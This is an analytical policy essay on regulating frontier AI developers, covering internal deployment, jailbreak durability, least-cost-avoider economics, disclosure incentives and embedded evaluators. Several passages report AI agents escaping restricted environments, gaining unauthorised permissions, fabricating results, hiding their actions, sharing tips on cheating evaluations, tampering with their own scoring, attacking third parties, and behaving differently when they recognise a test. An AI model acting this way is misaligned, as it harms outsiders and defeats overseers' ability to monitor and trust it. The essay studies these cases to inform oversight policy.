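Unlike a model being tested, which should have almost no access to anything, a model that helps staff write code or run experiments may need extensive access, so it could do harm without breaking in anywhere. It might damage systems by pursuing a task too single-mindedly, insert flaws into important software, or carry out a malicious employee's requests. If the company's monitoring missed this, nobody outside would know until the effects reached them, and even then they might not recognise the cause.

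*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that developers may configure their in-house models differently from the ones they sell, give them privileged access, and use them for higher-stakes work. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced future systems to be used inside the companies that build them before anyone else gets them. They worry that a model with aims its developers did not intend could gain influence over AI research, and that people could lose control of the systems that follow. They also worry that models working as intended could give a few people at one company enormous power without anyone outside noticing.

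There is now evidence about misbehaviour, though less about power. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Its May 2026 report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Some agents escaped from restricted environments or gained unauthorised permissions. Others fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done. The incidents show that this misbehaviour happens, but its frequency can't be calculated without the number of tasks the agents attempted.

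Companies have struggled to keep up with their own use of these tools. Anthropic acknowledges that by April 2026 it was running autonomous agents internally on a scale that its traditional access controls and monitoring were not built for. OpenAI's July incident suggests what could follow. Its agents read 956 stored secrets in the company's internal systems. In a separate test, another unreleased model then found material those agents had left behind and used it to obtain administrator access. Those models had to break in, but a company might give an agent some of that access from the start for ordinary engineering work.

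There is much less evidence for the worry about concentrated power, because none of these incidents involved company leaders using a secret model to gain an advantage. The cryptography findings come closest, since two companies held knowledge that would be very valuable to any intelligence service, but both say they reported it to the government.

### Models that help build their successors

AI companies use their models to do AI research, which poses two risks. The models might speed up the research so much that capabilities advance faster than staff can test them or build safeguards. A flawed model might also write training tasks, grade answers or review code in ways that pass its flaws on to the next model. Outsiders would not see either process, so before releasing a model, a company might build several generations that regulators don't know about, each helping to make the next.

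Regulators who care about released models also have a reason to care about unreleased ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that current decisions about internal use determine what companies can release later.

Much of this remains a forecast. According to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026), Anthropic said in February 2026 that it already knew when it released Claude Opus 4.5 that future models would come close to its threshold for autonomous AI research. The company had therefore promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its models. In the report on Opus 4.6, it judged the overall risk of catastrophe very low.

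Other evidence suggests that human checking can fall behind. Anthropic trains models on large numbers of artificial tasks, and by spring 2026 it was producing them faster than it could vet them. It stopped changing the tasks for about a month and found problems with more than a tenth of them. To see what bad tasks can do, its researchers trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment, attacked other companies' systems and tampered with its own scoring. Anthropic's publicly available models did not misbehave to the same degree.

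Using AI to check AI would relieve the shortage of human reviewers, but the checkers can fail too. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, it missed the incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. A company that relied on such monitors to supervise automated research could let the same error through repeatedly. Nobody has shown this happening across generations of models, so the evidence supports individual steps in the forecast more than the outcome.

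### Objections from forecasts, incentives and existing law

Sceptics can fairly point out that the 2026 incidents led to no catastrophe. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data, and the most serious case in Anthropic's first review exposed several hundred rows of a company's database. At the beginning of August, Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* said that disclosures by two laboratories did not establish an industry pattern, although the risk was "no longer hypothetical". Disclosures by Meta and Google have since weakened the argument against an industry pattern.

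The objection is stronger against some routes to harm than others. Accidents in testing have already hurt outsiders, and METR has documented models misbehaving in internal use. Severe harm from the theft of model weights or from automated research is still a prediction. For these predicted harms, it is reasonable to ask developers for information and basic precautions now, and to require more evidence before imposing anything that would stop research.

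Another objection is that companies already have strong reasons to guard their models. This is largely right about theft, because a model's weights are extremely valuable to the company that owns them. Companies have also taken expensive steps that no general duty in American law required. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused part of its training and kept its largest planned run on hold.

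But a developer's interests diverge from the public's when other people bear the loss. If a model is stolen, its developer might lose its lead over rivals, while everyone else might suffer far greater harm. Their interests diverge even more over accidents. Anthropic's security drive in the spring concentrated on its own systems and overlooked evaluations, especially those run by contractors, and its models attacked strangers during those tests. OpenAI had effective monitoring but left it off.

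Companies also have reasons not to disclose incidents. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents spent about two months using a largely dormant programming site to swap tips on cheating in evaluations, making more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to stay silent, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. OpenAI also argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents, which is a fairly good reason to create one.

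The third objection is that existing law covers accidents. If a model damages someone's systems, they can sue the developer for negligence, and officials can investigate. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the Hugging Face breach, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve documents. New rules for developers might therefore duplicate law that already works.

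That answer is reasonable when the victim knows what happened. But two of Anthropic's victims had not noticed, and people can't sue over an injury they don't know about. Existing law is even weaker against theft, where the thief does the damage and may be a foreign government. Product liability may also be hard to apply when the developer has not yet put a product on the market.

### Duties that could apply before release

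The incidents are the best argument for requiring that models be contained and monitored during high-risk tests. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that the environment is sealed, check that its tasks can be solved, tell the model what is out of bounds, and monitor the run in real time. A regulator could turn these practices into a standard and also require, as OpenAI learned, that someone have the authority to stop a run. These duties matter more if the law requires dangerous-capability tests, because long runs without safeguards give the most informative results and are also the conditions in which models attacked third parties.

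Incident reporting would have to begin during training and include serious near misses. Developers should also have to tell the people affected, since some would otherwise never find out. Nolan notes that no US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki episode, though European law may have required a report. In September the company published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports of concerning behaviour. Because the scheme is voluntary, the company decides what to disclose and may leave out the most embarrassing incident. Some reports should stay confidential. Publishing the details of the cryptographic weaknesses would have helped attackers more than anyone else, so a government office that can receive and protect such reports would be more useful than a public register.

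After a serious incident, someone other than the developer should set the terms of the investigation. OpenAI brought in researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, but gave them only a few days on site and limited the review to roughly the week of the breach. The review also left out a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after that week. Anthropic's later agreement with METR is more generous, but it is voluntary. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information.

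The theft of a model could harm everyone else more than it harms the developer, and a security standard with outside checks would address that gap. Regular confidential reports to government would suit the present evidence on internal deployment and automated research. A developer could state what its most capable internal models can do, what systems they can reach, and how much of its research they carry out. Reporting would be a small burden compared with delaying a model, and it would let a government notice a sudden acceleration before the next release.

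Requiring a licence to train a frontier model or use it internally is harder to justify than requiring reports. A licence could prevent harm that would otherwise be reported only afterwards, but the regulator would need a way to tell which models to hold back. Anthropic's own audits did not predict its models' behaviour, so a regulator relying on the same audits would probably have approved the models.

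## Whether the developer can prevent harm more cheaply than those downstream

People outside the company developing a model can do little to prevent harm from it until its release, but thousands of them can help after that. A bank that builds the model into its app can limit the payments the model makes, and an email provider can catch fraudulent messages regardless of who or what wrote them. Supporters of developer duties argue that one precaution by the developer can often prevent as much harm as thousands of precautions by others, at a lower cost.

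This reasoning goes back to *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), in which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimize the total of the harm accidents do, what people spend or give up to avoid them, and the expense of running the legal system. Spending $2 million to prevent $1 million of harm would therefore be a mistake. When several parties could prevent the same accident, the burden should fall on the one that can do so most cheaply, called the least-cost avoider. Some people would use the same test to decide who pays after an accident.

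This test places the obligation on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, even if someone else is at fault. A driver who brakes too late is to blame for the crash, but if a $50 sensor would prevent most such crashes, it may make sense to require carmakers to fit one. Taken literally, the test would always place the obligation for preventing fraud on the criminal, who can refrain from it at no cost. To be useful, it has to compare parties who will change their behaviour in response to the law. a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* would concentrate on the people who misuse AI, and calls regulating development "a bank shot", but the law has little influence over terrorists and hostile states.

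### One fix or ten thousand

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 firms build the same model into their customer service, and that a fault in the model lets text hidden in an email cause it to send a customer's data to a stranger. If nobody acts, the fault does $20,000 of harm a year at each firm, or $200 million in all. The developer could retrain the model for $10 million and prevent 90 per cent of the harm. Or each firm could buy a filter for $5,000, which would prevent only 60 per cent because it catches some of the effects of the fault without fixing it.

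The fault might instead be that the model sometimes misreads an instruction and pays the wrong person. Only 100 of the 10,000 firms let it make payments without approval, and each loses $200,000 a year. The developer can't tell which firms these are, so it would have to make the model refuse payment tasks for everyone. That would prevent 90 per cent of the harm, but it would cost $10 million to build and make the model worth $4,000 less to each firm. The 100 firms could instead have an employee approve each payment, which would cost $20,000 a firm and prevent 95 per cent of the harm.

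| Fault | Who acts | Cost of precautions | Lost usefulness | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked data | Nobody | $0 | $0 | $200 million | $200 million |
| Leaked data | 10,000 firms | $50 million | $0 | $80 million | $130 million |
| Leaked data | Developer | $10 million | $0 | $20 million | $30 million |
| Wrong payments | Nobody | $0 | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
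| Wrong payments | 100 firms | $2 million | $0 | $1 million | $3 million |
| Wrong payments | Developer | $10 million | $40 million | $2 million | $52 million |

The developer should fix the leak. After that, the filters are no longer worth buying, because each would cost $5,000 and prevent at most $1,200 of the remaining harm. For the wrong payments, the developer's fix is worse than doing nothing. That danger comes from a permission that 100 firms chose to give and can withdraw without affecting anyone else.

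The first result also depends on the number of deployers. With filters, each firm bears $13,000 in costs and remaining harm. With retraining, each bears $2,000 plus its share of the $10 million, so filters are cheaper if there are fewer than about 900 firms. Popular models have far more deployers than that. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, report that a Microsoft service through which customers can use and modify OpenAI's models grew from over 1,000 organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by the end of that year. Filters would also be cheaper if retraining made the model worse at its ordinary work and this cost the average firm more than $10,000 a year.

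Legislators rarely know how much prevention would cost each party. In doubtful cases, Calabresi favoured putting the burden on the party that could most easily get someone else to take the precaution if the law had picked the wrong one. A developer has a contract with every paying customer and can write precautions into it, whereas 10,000 deployers would struggle to jointly fund retraining. This favours placing the first duty on the developer of a hosted model, one that runs on servers the developer controls. The argument is much weaker for open-weight models, because licence terms do little to constrain an anonymous person who has downloaded a copy.

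### Faults that deployers can hardly repair

A firm that uses a hosted model can filter its inputs and outputs, but it can't retrain the model or inspect its internal activity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a safeguard that monitors this activity as the model generates an answer. If the activity suggests something harmful, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it. Only a company that runs the model can do this. OpenAI also looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations, while a deployer sees only its own traffic.

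Searching for weaknesses is also expensive, but it only has to be done once. OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of computing on specialised chips looking for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards that work for many harmful requests. At an assumed $2 an hour, that comes to $1.4 million, or $140 each if spread across 10,000 deployers. The best attack it found succeeded on 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks against the original safeguards. OpenAI then strengthened the safeguards, which protected every customer with no work on their part, and the attack failed on all the tasks.

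The drawback of building many products on one model is that they all share its faults. In June 2026 Amazon reportedly found a jailbreak that let Anthropic's Fable model search for software vulnerabilities. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, this prompted the US government to bar non-citizens from using Fable and another Anthropic model. Anthropic couldn't tell citizens from non-citizens, so it suspended access for everyone. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, it announced Fable's return with a new system to detect and block jailbreaks. One repair had reached every product built on the model, but many customers with no interest in hacking had lost the service in the meantime, which a fair accounting would count as lost usefulness.

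Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer fix every copy. It can release a corrected version, which honest deployers will probably install, but an attacker will keep the faulty one. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, adds that anyone running an open-weight model can also switch off the separate monitoring systems.

The developer can therefore prevent harm most cheaply before publication. For instance, it might leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never acquires a harmful ability. AISI tested this approach on open-weight protein models and reported in October 2026 that it removed the harmful ability without much damage to their other abilities, but that further training might restore the harmful ability.

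dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, a 2026 essay by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, accepts that release could be the last moment at which anyone has meaningful control of a dangerous model. The essay still sets a high bar for blocking one. The model would have to make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and blocking it would have to reduce the danger appreciably. The second condition matters because a ban achieves little if another company soon publishes an equally capable model. The author had seen no public evidence by July 2026 that any open-weight model was dangerous enough, though he expected one to be eventually. Irreversibility is a good reason to require careful testing before publication. It is a poor reason to require monitoring or recall afterwards, since the developer can do neither.

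### How long safeguards hold

One set of developer safeguards could protect every product, but that would hardly matter if the safeguards failed immediately. AISI's experts took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for requests related to biological weapons on one leading model. They also found one on another model released six months later, but it took them over seven hours.

Progress has been uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) reported that one model took about five hours to break with requests about biological misuse, but about ten minutes with other harmful requests. The latest models from different developers took between about 30 minutes and about five hours, and open-weight models were some 15 times easier to break. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. AISI found that the effort a company had put into its defences mattered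 most. This supports a legal duty because it suggests that developers who are made to spend more on safeguards will get better ones.

The 2026 evidence on hacking is less encouraging. AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds, and although OpenAI strengthened the safeguards between rounds, AISI found universal jailbreaks every time, often within hours. Unlike real attackers, the testers could see how the safeguards were judging their requests. OpenAI says it worked to fix each jailbreak before launch, but AISI expected to find more like them. In February, AISI had also announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert work may become a poor measure of how hard an attack is.

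OpenAI reports that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI measured the share of requests refused, whereas AISI measured the hours needed to break the safeguards. AISI's GPT-5.6 result concerns hacking and testers with unusual access. Neither result shows whether the time needed to break the biological safeguards has kept rising since 2025.

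Seven hours is less than a day's work for a well-funded group with the right skills, so safeguards like these will not stop a hostile state. They should stop many others, since AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts. The cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, and somebody will eventually offer that ability without protection. Safeguards give hospitals, software companies and governments time to prepare before that happens, which AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". Safeguards on the model therefore make downstream defences more effective, and it would be wrong to choose between the two on price alone.

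### The cost of blocking too much

a16z concedes that the least-cost argument has intuitive appeal, because users can't rewrite a model's weights. Its objection is that safeguards at the level of the model are often overbroad. Imagine an application that refuses to produce illegal content but will give in to a user who manipulates it persistently. To bring the risk close to zero, the company might have to make users choose from set prompts, refuse whole subjects, or give blander answers to everybody. Honest users would lose a great deal so that the company could stop a few dishonest ones. a16z fears that some companies would then not release useful products at all, including products safer than those people use now.

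This is the same problem as the wrong payments in the table, and OpenAI has encountered it. The safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as those on earlier models. The company admits that the new safeguards also hinder legitimate users, who can retry a blocked request on a less capable model.

But the loss of usefulness is not fixed, and a developer can evidently give honest biologists far more help while giving up only a little safety. In OpenAI's tests of harmless requests about advanced biology, GPT-5.4 wrongly refused about 30 per cent, GPT-5.5 about 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1 per cent. On the most dangerous biology requests, the share of unsafe answers rose from 3.9 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 5.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are for the models alone, without the separate monitoring systems that block some unsafe answers.

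Developers can also find out more about who is using their models. Security professionals and biology laboratories can apply to OpenAI for wider access. OpenAI checks their identity or institution before granting it, and continues to monitor them. This vetting gives the developer some of the context that a model lacks, although an amateur security researcher may find it harder to qualify than a large company.

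The strength of a16z's objection depends on the kind of harm. A request to find a flaw in some software looks much the same whether it comes from the owner or a thief, so any filter will make many mistakes. Few honest people, however, need help making a respiratory virus easier to grow. AISI suggests that misuse may be easier to guard against when fewer legitimate requests resemble it. OpenAI's monitors fit this pattern, catching 95 per cent of high-risk biology material and 81 per cent of high-risk hacking material in the company's tests. The least-cost argument is therefore strong for help with biological weapons and weaker for hacking, while a16z is probably right about everyday fraud.

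### Defences outside the model

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor extend their earlier argument about phishing emails into a general strategy of defending downstream of the model, where they expect AI to help defenders. Against accidents, they recommend ordinary engineering, such as giving a system only the permissions it needs. They prefer that governments make society more resilient rather than try to keep powerful models in a few hands.

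Downstream defences have the great advantage of working whatever model the attacker uses. An email filter stops a fraudulent message whether it was written with Claude, a stolen model or no AI at all, whereas Anthropic's safeguards protect nobody from a criminal who uses another company's model. Narayanan and Kapoor also draw the opposite lesson from shared faults, arguing that if one flaw can expose every product built on a model, that is a reason to avoid depending on so few models.

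Deployers also make decisions that no developer can make for them. An essay on dri.es gives the example of a coding assistant that writes a command that alters a database. Whether the command runs depends on the permissions somebody gave the assistant, and a mistake can be reversed only if somebody kept a backup. The essay compares AI to driving, where the law sets safety standards for carmakers, tests drivers and licenses bars. It proposes that each party involved in AI should likewise have duties over the decisions it controls.

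Still, building and maintaining downstream defences may be expensive and slow. The open-source maintainers who received Anthropic's reports of software flaws, for example, were overstretched. Downstream regulation has drawbacks too. Ritchie and colleagues note that the British government, which preferred to leave AI to each sector's regulators, acknowledged in 2021 that this could produce contradictory rules and overlapping responsibilities.

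Downstream defences also improve after they fail. A company running an email filter can learn from each phishing message that gets through, but there may be no time to do this after a pathogen is released. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that the developer should never be the only line of defence, and for most misuse it should not be the main one. But for mass-casualty weapons, a developer's safeguard is worth adding to downstream defences even if it stops only some attackers.

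Some precautions need both the developer and the downstream firm. A firm whose app serves many people through OpenAI's model can attach an identifier to each user's requests. OpenAI can then act against one abusive user without cutting off the whole app. OpenAI could not identify that user without the firm's help, and its monitoring may catch abuse that the firm would not recognise.

### When someone else changes the model

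The least-cost argument rests on the assumption that the model in the product is still the one the developer built. Williams and colleagues show how easily that assumption can fail. They use "downstream developers" for people who modify someone else's model, by training it further or adding tools and software around it. Research they cite found that most of the techniques studied improved a model's test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Further training typically cost under 1 per cent of the original training. On those figures, someone could spend less than $1 million on a model that cost $100 million to train and improve it more than the developer would with five times the computation.

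Modifiers can also damage safeguards, sometimes by accident. In one experiment, further training on ordinary, harmless data made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In another, researchers used OpenAI's customisation service to train GPT-4 covertly to act on harmful instructions. A developer can't foresee every such change, and the modifier may not know enough about the original model to notice the damage, so it is unclear which of them could prevent harm more cheaply. Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases of a modified model causing real harm, though this may be because reports of misuse seldom mention whether anyone had altered the model.

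Williams and colleagues would have the law focus first on the original developer rather than on modifiers, because modifiers number in the thousands, many are small, and a regulator would struggle to supervise them all. The developer would have to consider likely modifications when it assesses a model's risks, and take precautions where feasible. It might test the model with extra tools attached, leave a safety margin for later improvements, or check who is customising it. Williams and colleagues admit that many of these precautions are impractical for open-weight models, which are also the easiest to modify.

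Modifiers would get voluntary guidance at first. If harm from modified models mounted, the law could impose duties on those who altered a regulated model and either knowingly weakened its safeguards significantly or had other reason to think they had made it unacceptably dangerous. They would have to register and show that the risk was still acceptable. These duties would apply to a company that removed a model's refusals about chemical weapons, but normally not to a hospital that trained a model to summarise patient notes.

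Rules that bound only the original developer would also be easy to evade. Williams and colleagues point out that a company forbidden to train its model on certain dangerous data could set up a subsidiary to do that training after release. Criminals who secretly modify a downloaded model will not register with anyone, so the law can do little to stop them except by regulating the developer's decision to publish the weights.

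## What developers know that nobody else does

Deciding who can prevent a harm most cheaply requires knowing how often a model goes wrong, how well its safeguards hold and what people use it for. The developer knows more about this than anyone else. Customers can test the released model with its safeguards on, but they can't see how the developer made it or what it is building next. Supporters of the information argument conclude that the law should make developers share what they know, so that governments, deployers and victims can make better decisions.

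| What the developer can see | Who else could use it | The decision it would improve |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and methods | A hospital choosing a model | Whether to trust a high score on a medical exam, which means little if the exam questions were in the training data |
| Models it has not released | A government | When to warn banks and power companies about a new hacking ability |
| The model without its safeguards | A government | How strictly the developer must guard the weights, since a thief could remove the safeguards |
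| Tests the model failed | A bank building a product | Which tasks to withhold from the model or have an employee check |
| Usage records | A police force or health agency | Which kinds of misuse are common enough to deserve staff and money |
| Break-ins and near misses | A company that a model attacked | Whether to replace its passwords, and whom to sue |
| Plans for the next model | A government | How soon to have testers and defences ready |

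Outsiders could learn some of this themselves, since a well-funded laboratory can test any released model and often get past its safeguards. But they can't test a model they don't know exists, and testing won't reveal a company's usage records or plans. A government that learns of a new hacking ability three months before release, rather than on the day, can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

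### Why silence can pay

Sellers sometimes reveal private information even when no law requires it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under certain conditions, sellers will disclose even fairly bad news about their products, because buyers assume that a silent seller is hiding something worse.

Suppose that AI companies have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, that each company can prove its own score, and that buyers pay more for a safer model. If no company publishes its score, buyers assume each one scores 50, the average, so every company above 50 gains by publishing. Buyers then realise that the remaining companies all score below 50 and assume they average 25, which makes publishing worthwhile for every company above 25. This process, which economists call unravelling, repeats until only a company with a score of 0 has no reason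 to publish.

Sellers do disclose voluntarily, up to a point. In a 2000 study of American salad dressings, Alan Mathios found that before nutrition labels became compulsory, every low-fat dressing had one but most fattier dressings did not. The fattiest dressings lost market share once the law required labels.

Frontier AI companies have more reason to stay silent than makers of salad dressing, because most of the conditions for voluntary disclosure don't hold for them. One condition is that disclosure does the company little harm. If publishing gives away secrets worth 20 points to a company, those scoring below 40 will keep quiet, and buyers will assume they score 20. A company scoring 40 gains nothing by publishing, because losing the secrets brings it down to 20 too.

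Buyers also have to know that a company has results to publish. Suppose publishing is free but half the companies have never run the tests, and buyers can't tell which half. A silent company may be hiding a bad score or may have no score, so buyers treat it as if it had scored about 41, and any company that scores lower does better by keeping quiet. A company may also prefer not to know how its model would score. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which found "strategic overlooking" of "uncomfortable knowledge". A duty to publish test results therefore has to come with a duty to run the tests, especially if fear of liability discourages companies from testing.

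AI companies' safety claims are much harder to check than the fat content of a salad dressing, which any laboratory can measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, finds companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their models too imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly. If a careful company and a careless one can both write that the risk is low, readers learn little from the statement, and a company that leaves it out looks no worse. People may also be too trusting of companies that withhold information. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people were not suspicious enough of those who did so.

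The most serious failure is that buyers have less reason to ask about harms that would fall mostly on other people. A bank will ask whether a model leaks customer data, and may go elsewhere if the developer won't answer. It has much less reason to ask whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen, because the bank would bear only a tiny part of that harm. Most of the people who would bear it buy nothing from the developer, so they can't respond to its silence by paying less. Companies care about their reputations, and several publish long safety documents that go well beyond what most customers need, but a company that disclosed less would probably lose few sales.

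### How much companies publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computation; 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and safeguards; and 36 cover its distribution and use. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, and gathered the evidence themselves for six, including Anthropic.

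The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was just under 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. OpenAI's score fell 14 points in a year, Meta's fell 29 and Mistral's fell 37, while the scores of Amazon, Anthropic and Google each fell two to six points.

The fall is partly due to changes in the index, whose 2025 edition used new indicators and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Much of the earlier rise came from information that companies first made public in their reports to the index, so it depended on their willingness to take part. But some companies clearly became less transparent. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computation and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

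IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, those two companies share no information about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these large companies want to avoid the bottom of the table but see little to gain from being at the top.

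Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four companies selling mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as the others for disclosing what goes into their models. This fits the economists' argument rather well, since business customers can ask questions before they sign a contract. The index is a weaker guide to safety, because a company gets as many points for disclosing its water use as its risk thresholds. IBM's models are also well behind the frontier, so its score is little evidence of what OpenAI would lose by being as open.

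Companies disclosed least about training data, computation, how people use their models and how that use affects the economy. They published plenty of test results, but often in too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, which the hospital in the table would need to know. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to fill many of these gaps. The information companies do publish is also scattered. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the non-profit Partnership on AI reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to judge how well 13 providers document the use and effects of their models.

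### Evaluators inside the companies

A developer can also let outsiders examine its secrets and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as training details, is commercially sensitive.

METR tried this early in 2026, in the assessment that documented agents at four companies acting against their users' intentions. The companies gave METR a wide range of unpublished information and access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* lists several concessions. Any company could withdraw partway through without METR announcing it. Companies could redact information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it considered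 the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also dropped some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced its decisions.

In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove sensitive information in categories set beforehand, and Anthropic decides what falls into them.

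METR's work on automated research, published on 5 November, shows how redaction can prevent readers from checking a finding. A small team spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It had internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, though Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the information could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions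 and whether its findings depended on the missing material, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check the estimate.

Even so, the public learned something from METR's access. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A government official with only the public version would have had good reason to think there was more time.

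Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face breach, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible along with their verdicts. Outside scientists, who have much less to gain from faster AI development than company employees do, could then form their own views. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from one a company chose for being friendly. METR's November assessment fell well short of this standard, mostly because of Anthropic's redactions.

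OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations, announced in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI. They will look for signs that models try to undermine the controls on them or their own or their successors' alignment, meaning the training that makes them do what people intend, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will also examine whether training rewards such behaviour and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce, another evaluator, will spend six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The other two organisations are METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

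All four work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the arrangement as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the pilot fell short of Altman's pledge.

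Mowshowitz also points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do any of this, so OpenAI can narrow or end it. A legal right of access would prevent a company from quietly withdrawing access and make evaluators less dependent on its goodwill. Legislators would still have to decide who rules on redactions. They would also need some common methods, because inconsistent ones make evaluators' results hard to compare, according to remarks by Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman reported by EconoTimes.

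### When a model recognises a test

The information argument assumes that the developer knows how its model behaves, but this is not certain, because models can sometimes detect tests and may then behave differently. Apollo Research reports that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior.

This can badly mislead even an honest developer. Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves once in every 100 tasks it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 95 per cent of tests, a developer who runs 1,000 gets only 50 informative results and has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no misbehaviour. The model could then misbehave about 10,000 times in its first million real tasks. If it recognised no tests, the developer would almost certainly see the problem.

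A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked real computers that it took for a simulation, so a model that breaks rules in a test may be doing so partly because it thinks nothing is at stake. During training, automated graders reward some answers over others. In Apollo Research's work with OpenAI, models increasingly put what the graders rewarded ahead of users' instructions as this training went on. Cotra adds that it is hard to tell whether a company's training has simply taught its models to game the alignment tests.

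Developers have some ways around a model's ability to recognise tests. They can read its written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, study its behaviour in ordinary use, or check earlier versions to see when a behaviour first appeared. Outsiders can do little of this without the developer's help. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) therefore treats test recognition as one reason why checking only the finished model is not enough. The others are that some of the worst risks may arise during internal use, and that many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

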